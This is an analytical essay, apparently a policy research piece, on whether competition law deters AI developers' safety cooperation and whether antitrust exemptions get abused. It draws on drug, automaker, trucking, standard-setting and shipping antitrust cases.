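The European dispute concerned warnings about a drug that was already in wide use. Genentech developed both Avastin, a cancer drug, and Lucentis, a treatment for an eye disease that can destroy central vision. Outside the US, Roche sold Avastin and Novartis sold Lucentis. Doctors discovered that a small dose of Avastin, injected into the eye, also helped patients with the disease. The French competition authority's *Treatment for AMD* puts the cost of an injection in France at €30 to €40 for Avastin and €1,161 for Lucentis at its launch.

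Roche never applied for approval to sell Avastin as an eye treatment, and had little reason to. Its subsidiary Genentech earned licence fees on every sale of Lucentis, so both Roche and Novartis lost money when a doctor chose Avastin instead.

In February 2014 the Italian competition authority fined Roche about €90.6 million and Novartis about €92 million. It found that they had agreed to exaggerate the risks of using Avastin in the eye, both to doctors and to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and that this had cost the Italian health service about €45 million in 2012 alone. The companies appealed, and an Italian court put several questions to the Court of Justice.

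Roche argued that Avastin was not a lawful competitor to Lucentis, because much of the Avastin used in eyes came from businesses that had repackaged it without the required authorisation. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and Others* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union left that question to the medicines regulators and the national courts. If they have examined it, a competition authority must take their conclusion into account when it decides which products compete. Nobody had found the use of Avastin unlawful when the Italian authority made its decision, so the authority could treat the two drugs as rivals despite the legal uncertainty. The later *Meta* rules divide responsibility similarly but add a duty to consult.

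The court also explained when a safety claim restricts competition by object. EU law makes the company that holds a drug's marketing authorisation responsible for reporting its side effects, so Roche had a duty to report risks from Avastin, but Novartis did not. When two competitors agree on what to tell people about a drug that only one of them sells, the agreement may itself be evidence that they have an aim other than safety.

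The information also has to be misleading. The court said it would be if the companies meant to confuse the EMA and make the public overestimate the risk while the science was still uncertain. The Italian authority therefore did not have to prove that Avastin was perfectly safe. An agreement to spread such information in order to protect a rival product is a restriction by object, and it cannot qualify for the exception in Article 101(3) because misleading people is never indispensable.

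The EMA's response to Roche was useful evidence. Roche had asked the EMA to list certain effects as adverse reactions to Avastin, but the EMA and the Commission agreed only to mention them among the special warnings. The EMA evidently thought that doctors should know about the risk but that Roche had overstated it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italian Competition Law Newsletter* (2019) reports that Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines in July 2019. The court did not accept that Roche had merely wanted to limit its legal liability.

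### Warnings with some basis in fact

A French case about the same drugs has been harder to resolve. In 2020 the French authority fined Novartis, Roche and Genentech €444 million for abusing a collective dominant position. One accusation was that Roche had delayed a publicly funded trial comparing the two drugs by taking 16 months to hand over samples of Avastin. The trial eventually found that the drugs worked equally well and detected no difference in safety.

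A Paris appeal court annulled the fines in 2023. It thought the companies' statements were measured and had enough basis in fact. It also held that Roche's delay had done no harm, because a new French law had stopped doctors from prescribing Avastin for the eye disease before the trial could have reported its results. The Cour de cassation, France's top civil court, rejected this reasoning in its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025). It held that the appeal court should have asked whether Novartis was trying to keep a competitor out, and what harm the delay could have done at the time. It sent the case back to Paris, so the fines are not final. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis adds in *French Supreme Court Reinstates €444 Million Fines on Novartis, Roche and Genentech* (2025) that companies found to have committed an abuse can still invoke freedom of expression to avoid a penalty.

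In October 2024, the European Commission fined Teva €462.6 million, partly for casting doubt on the safety of a rival multiple sclerosis drug. According to ABC News' *EU Commission fines Teva $500 million*, the Commission said that health authorities' findings contradicted Teva's claims. This case was easier because the Commission could rely on those findings instead of judging the science itself.

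### Paying a rival to stay out

The US Supreme Court had to decide whether companies that settled a dispute within a regulated system were immune from antitrust law. Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and obtained a patent on it in 2003. Actavis applied to sell a generic version later that year, and Solvay sued. They settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for marketing services.

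The lower courts threw out the FTC's case because the patent entitled Solvay to exclude competitors until it expired. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc* (2013). According to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), the court held that such settlements are neither immune from antitrust challenge nor presumed illegal, and told judges to apply the rule of reason. The patent might have been invalid, and a large payment with no other explanation suggests that its owner feared it was.

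Suppose a future AI safety agency licenses frontier models, and an established developer pays a newcomer $50 million to withdraw its application for 18 months. Both companies say the newcomer's model needs more safety work. But if the model is dangerous, the agency can refuse the licence without anyone paying, so the payment would suggest that the established developer expected the agency to approve it.

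The FTC could examine settlements like Solvay's because companies have to disclose them. Under a 2003 statute, companies that settle certain patent disputes over generic drugs must file the agreement with the FTC and the Justice Department within ten business days and describe any unwritten terms. In 2009 Bristol-Myers Squibb paid a $2.1 million penalty for concealing unwritten promises it had made to a generic company about Plavix, Bristol's blood thinner. The agencies do not approve these agreements, and can sue later even if they do nothing at first.

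Without the filings, nobody would have known how many settlements might have involved payment for delay. The FTC counted 40 in the 2012 fiscal year and 14 in 2015. *Actavis* probably explains much of the fall.

### What carries over to AI

Access to AI systems could cause disputes much like those over drug samples. Suppose a developer releases a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a security company that was not selected needs the model to test a product that competes with the developer's own. The developer may refuse because it fears misuse, competition, or both. A law modelled on the CREATES Act would let a safety regulator decide whether the security company's precautions were good enough and let a court settle disputes over price and delay. It would need a much shorter deadline than the Act's 120 days, since a model can be out of date by then.

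Refusals would also be justified more often than they were for drugs. A generic company uses up its samples, but someone who steals a model can copy it without limit. Even supervised access may let a rival use the model's answers to train its own. The regulator would have to judge the applicant's security and its plans for the results, as well as the danger to people in a test.

The comparison is weakest on the science. For most generic drugs, the FDA uses standard statistical limits to decide whether the body absorbs the copy to nearly the same extent as the original. Trials in several countries compared Avastin with Lucentis directly. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent to these tests, and even OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models did not support exact comparisons. An AI regulator could probably judge whether an applicant had adequate locks, logs and staff checks, but would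 find it much harder to judge how dangerous the model was.

This uncertainty matters most for warnings. Suppose developers A and B jointly tell hospitals that C's cheaper model gives dangerous medical advice. The rule in *Hoffmann-La Roche* would cover a misleading campaign, but the competition authority might have no reliable test to check the claim against. It would then have to look for other evidence, such as results A and B left out or emails about winning C's customers. A joint warning is less suspicious in AI than it was for Avastin, because developers have good reasons to test one another's models. If they feared a fine whenever the evidence was incomplete, they might keep quiet about a real danger. A and B could protect themselves by sending the AI Office all their results, including those favourable to C, before approaching any hospital.

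A filing duty would be the easiest of these rules to copy, because it does not require anyone to measure risk. The drug companies that asked for clearance during the pandemic disclosed their plans voluntarily, but a filing duty would also cover companies that would rather not disclose theirs. If four developers began a 75-day pause on 10 March and had ten business days to file their agreement, the competition authorities would have it by 24 March, with 61 days of the pause left. They could then ask the safety regulator whether the danger justified the remaining two months.

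## Does competition law deter safety work, and have exemptions been abused?

AI developers do not have to report a joint safety test that they dropped on their lawyers' advice, whereas drug companies had to file their settlements, which allowed the FTC to count them. People who think competition law deters safety work must therefore infer it from what developers say and from projects that seem to be missing, while those who think exemptions lead to abuse can draw on court judgments and price data from other industries.

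### What developers have said and done

Anthropic has wanted clearer rules since at least 2024, when it told a US government agency that regulators should "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination", as Felstead notes. It later said clarity would help determine "whether and how" developers could collaborate on safety standards. Anthropic did not name a project it had given up in either remark.

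ICLE thinks the harm from competition law lies mostly in safety collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that the law deters safety work hard to test. Developers also have an interest in making that claim. Clearer rules would lower their legal risk whether or not they planned to cooperate more, and a company that does not want a rival to see its next model can blame antitrust law.

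Commercial pressure may explain the absence of a pause just as well as competition law does. Axios wrote in July that no developer can risk slowing down alone. Without a way to check on one another, developers might not pause even if Congress gave them full antitrust immunity.

The timing of AI companies' cooperation suggests that official guidance matters less than its supporters think. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. Three months later the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The companies might have cooperated more if the guidelines had still been in place.

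OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also shared information about attempts to copy their models despite legal doubts, as described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They may have gone ahead because copying threatened their revenue. The same doubts might deter companies from running a safety test that earns no money.

In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks and said he saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei had said that some coordination would need government support. Both could be right, since Lehane was speaking about safety work in general and Amodei was also thinking of limits on the pace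 of development. The airline precedent does not extend to such limits, because airlines share safety information without agreeing to fly less.

The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The Forum's members already exchange much of this information, so the bill might encourage fuller warnings, but it is weak evidence that competition law has prevented them.

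Stan notes that the consumers suing over the alleged slowdown pact are using the companies' talk of a waiver against them. Developers may therefore say less about their legal worries, as a cautious lawyer would now advise, which would make it even harder to observe whether competition law deters safety work.

### The carmakers' deal with California

The closest real test of deterrence began in July 2019, when Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California on vehicle emissions. Their new cars would average 51 miles per gallon by 2026, according to *Justice Department Investigates California Emissions Pact That Embarrassed Trump*, a news report reprinted by Pulse Uganda. The Trump administration wanted to lower the national standard to about 37 miles per gallon. The four companies had roughly 30% of the US market and intended to apply the terms nationwide.

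The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed:

- On 30 July 2019 senior officials discussed whether the carmakers had agreed to restrict output.
- On 6 August career lawyers in the Antitrust Division finished a draft memo. It concluded that the deal was potentially unlawful and that the likely defences would probably fail.
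- On 21 August President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter.
- On 22 August the division opened an investigation. A lawyer had less than two hours to turn the draft into the formal memo.
- On 28 August the division invited the carmakers to explain themselves. It later sent each of them a formal demand with a single question, which was whether they had agreed with one another.
- All four answered no, and the division closed the case in January 2020.

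Four automakers learned on 7 February 2020 that the U.S. had ended its antitrust probe into their emissions deal with California (Shepardson, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*, 2020).

John Elias, a lawyer in the department, suspected a political motive. In *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), he told a House committee that the investigation began the day after the president's tweets. Under questioning, he said it "did not appear to be in good faith", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2020). Five days before Elias testified, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told a senator that it had good reason to investigate because the announcement carried one signature block for all four carmakers and used the words "we all agree". It said it closed the case after learning that each company had made an agreement only with California.

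The inspector general found too little evidence of improper political influence to take the matter further, mainly because the research had started weeks before the tweets. But an official in the department's environment division had urged antitrust officials in an email to consider subpoenas, complaining that the deal's supporters wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President". Antitrust officials disowned the email. Some of their own staff objected to the investigation and thought the carmakers had a "powerful" defence, because the law protects joint efforts to influence government.

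The direct cost was small. The carmakers spent about five months under investigation, met officials and answered one question, and the department did not make them produce large numbers of documents. The effect on other companies is harder to judge:

| Carmaker | Before the investigation | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen | Had announced the deal | Signed separate agreements with California |
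| Volvo | Not in the deal | Signed its own agreement |
| Mercedes-Benz | Expected to join | Not among the signatories |
| General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota | Under White House pressure to stay out | Did not sign, and backed the federal government in court |

Mercedes is the best evidence of deterrence. California's governor had confirmed that it would join, according to Axios' *Big Auto's rupture with Trump* (2019). The German government then learned of the investigation and warned the company not to join, but this account comes from one anonymous source. The three companies in the last row provide little evidence, because Davenport and Tabuchi (2019) reported that a senior Trump adviser had summoned them to the White House in July, before any investigation began. IndustryWeek's *California and Automakers Finalize Emission Rules after Federal Challenge* (2020) confirms that they later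 sided with the federal government.

The investigation did not deter every automaker, since Volvo joined afterward. The form of the final deal may matter more to AI developers. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* describes "individual bilateral agreements", which ruled out the misunderstanding that the shared signature block had caused. AI developers could copy that form by each making a safety commitment to California and promising nothing to one another.

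### A second test, with trucks

In July 2023, four truck makers with about 99% of the US heavy-truck market, along with their trade association, signed a single agreement with California. The makers agreed to meet the state's emissions rules even if a court found that California had no power to impose them. The Federal Trade Commission (2025) investigated because competitors might try to enforce the limits against one another, and because the limits could outlast the public rules they were based on.

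The FTC closed the case in August 2025 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The truck makers promised never to enforce the agreement and never to sign another with either feature. Their trade association, which represents dozens of other manufacturers, made similar promises. This was a clearer change in conduct than any that followed the 2019 case, although Congress had blocked California's rules two months earlier and the agreement had lost most of its purpose.

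Neither episode shows the effect of antitrust law alone, because in both the administration also opposed the policy the companies supported. Together they suggest that an investigation can end or reshape a joint commitment without a fine or a trial. A coordinated pause written as one contract would be exposed to the same pressure, much more so than a joint test that leaves each developer free to release its own model.

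### Safety standards used against competitors

Some companies outside the leading group fear that cooperation on safety will be used against them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, called the leaders' request "a cartel by another name", as Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Gomez also has a commercial interest, but companies in other industries have misused safety standards in the way he fears.

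The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler safety code that many states and cities have made law. One section covers devices that cut off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. In 1971, a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated sales of these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's device cut off the fuel after a brief delay.

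A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for that section. He and the chairman worked on a letter asking the society whether a delay was acceptable. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable because the two men had used the authority it gave them.

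*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel tubing wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely adopted electrical code, and argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, and paid more than $100,000 to cover the recruits' fees and expenses. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390.

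The steel companies claimed antitrust law's protection for lobbying, arguing that governments would later adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the people who had made the decision were "unaccountable to the public and without official authority". A jury had put the plastic company's losses at $3.8 million, before the damages were tripled.

Neither case involved an exemption, but both show that a company can use a safety committee to harm a rival and that antitrust law can compensate the victim. An exemption that covered the writing of AI safety standards could remove that remedy. The risk of such misuse may be greater in AI, where committees are constrained by fewer settled tests than they are for boilers or wiring.

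### What long exemptions have cost

Congress set up the Antitrust Modernization Commission to review the antitrust laws. In its 2007 *Report and Recommendations*, the commission advised Congress to grant exemptions rarely, and only while their supporters could show that the conduct would otherwise be illegal and served a goal more important than competition. It also favoured giving exemptions expiry dates. It reasoned that an exemption usually gives large benefits to a few companies and spreads the cost over many customers, who have little reason to lobby against it. The commission did not measure what each exemption had cost.

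The Shipping Act of 1916 allowed ocean carriers to set rates together in groups called conferences, on the theory that unrestrained competition would ruin them and leave exporters without regular services. In a 1995 study for the FTC, Paul Clyde and James Reitzes found no clear link between a conference's market share and its rates, but they found lower rates where members could negotiate their own contracts with customers.

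Carsten Fink, Aaditya Mattoo and Ileana Cristina Neagu found a larger effect in *Trade in International Maritime Services* (2002). They estimated that opening up port services and breaking up carriers' agreements would together cut prices by about a third and save up to $3 billion on goods carried to the United States, with most of the saving coming from the end of the agreements. Congress had by then weakened the conferences by letting carriers sign confidential contracts. The EU ended its exemption for conferences in October 2008, but the effect on rates is hard to isolate because the financial crisis disrupted trade at the same time.

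The exemption allowed the carriers to set rates together, so they could raise prices without abusing it. An exemption limited to safety warnings would be far less dangerous. But the US shipping exemption still exists after 110 years, which is a good reason to put an expiry date in an AI statute.

Research ventures are closer to what AI developers propose. Felstead writes that supporters of the joint research statute, like supporters of an AI exemption now, argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back technology. The government had rarely challenged pure research ventures even before Congress passed the statute in 1984. The agencies publish a notice of each registered venture but no count of lawsuits against these ventures, so the value of the statute's protection is hard to estimate.

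In *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts used those registrations to look for collusion. They expected a venture's members to gain market share if it made them more efficient and to lose some if it helped them raise prices. They found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to several ventures at once, while ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to help customers.

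This supports a worry that Andrew Ferguson expressed in 2024, before he chaired the FTC, that exemptions for environmental agreements "may lead to collusion on other topics" (quoted in Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). The leading AI developers compete directly and already meet in several joint projects, so they resemble the riskier group. The evidence is indirect, though, because a fall in market share can have other causes.

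### Which claim has more support

The evidence that exemptions have been abused is stronger than the evidence that competition law deters safety work, at least for exemptions that let competitors limit prices or output for years. There is much less evidence about abuse of a short exemption for warnings. The Mercedes episode and the truck makers' promises show that an investigation can change what companies do, but no AI developer is known to have named a safety project that it cancelled because of antitrust law.

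A dated legal memo advising a developer against a test that its engineers were ready to run could provide evidence that competition law deters safety work. Such advice is normally confidential, so the developer would have to choose to release it. A change in the rules would provide better evidence. If Congress passed the Banks and Schiff bill, or the agencies issued new guidelines, researchers could compare the number of warnings and joint tests of unreleased models before and after. A sharp rise would suggest that legal risk had been holding developers back. If little changed, commercial secrecy would be the more likely obstacle.

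The case against a narrow exemption would weaken if companies had used one for years without competing less. The exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity statute is the obvious one to study. Researchers could check whether companies that shared threat information under it later raised prices or delayed products more than similar companies that did not share. They would need the companies' help, because the statute does not require anyone to report what they share.
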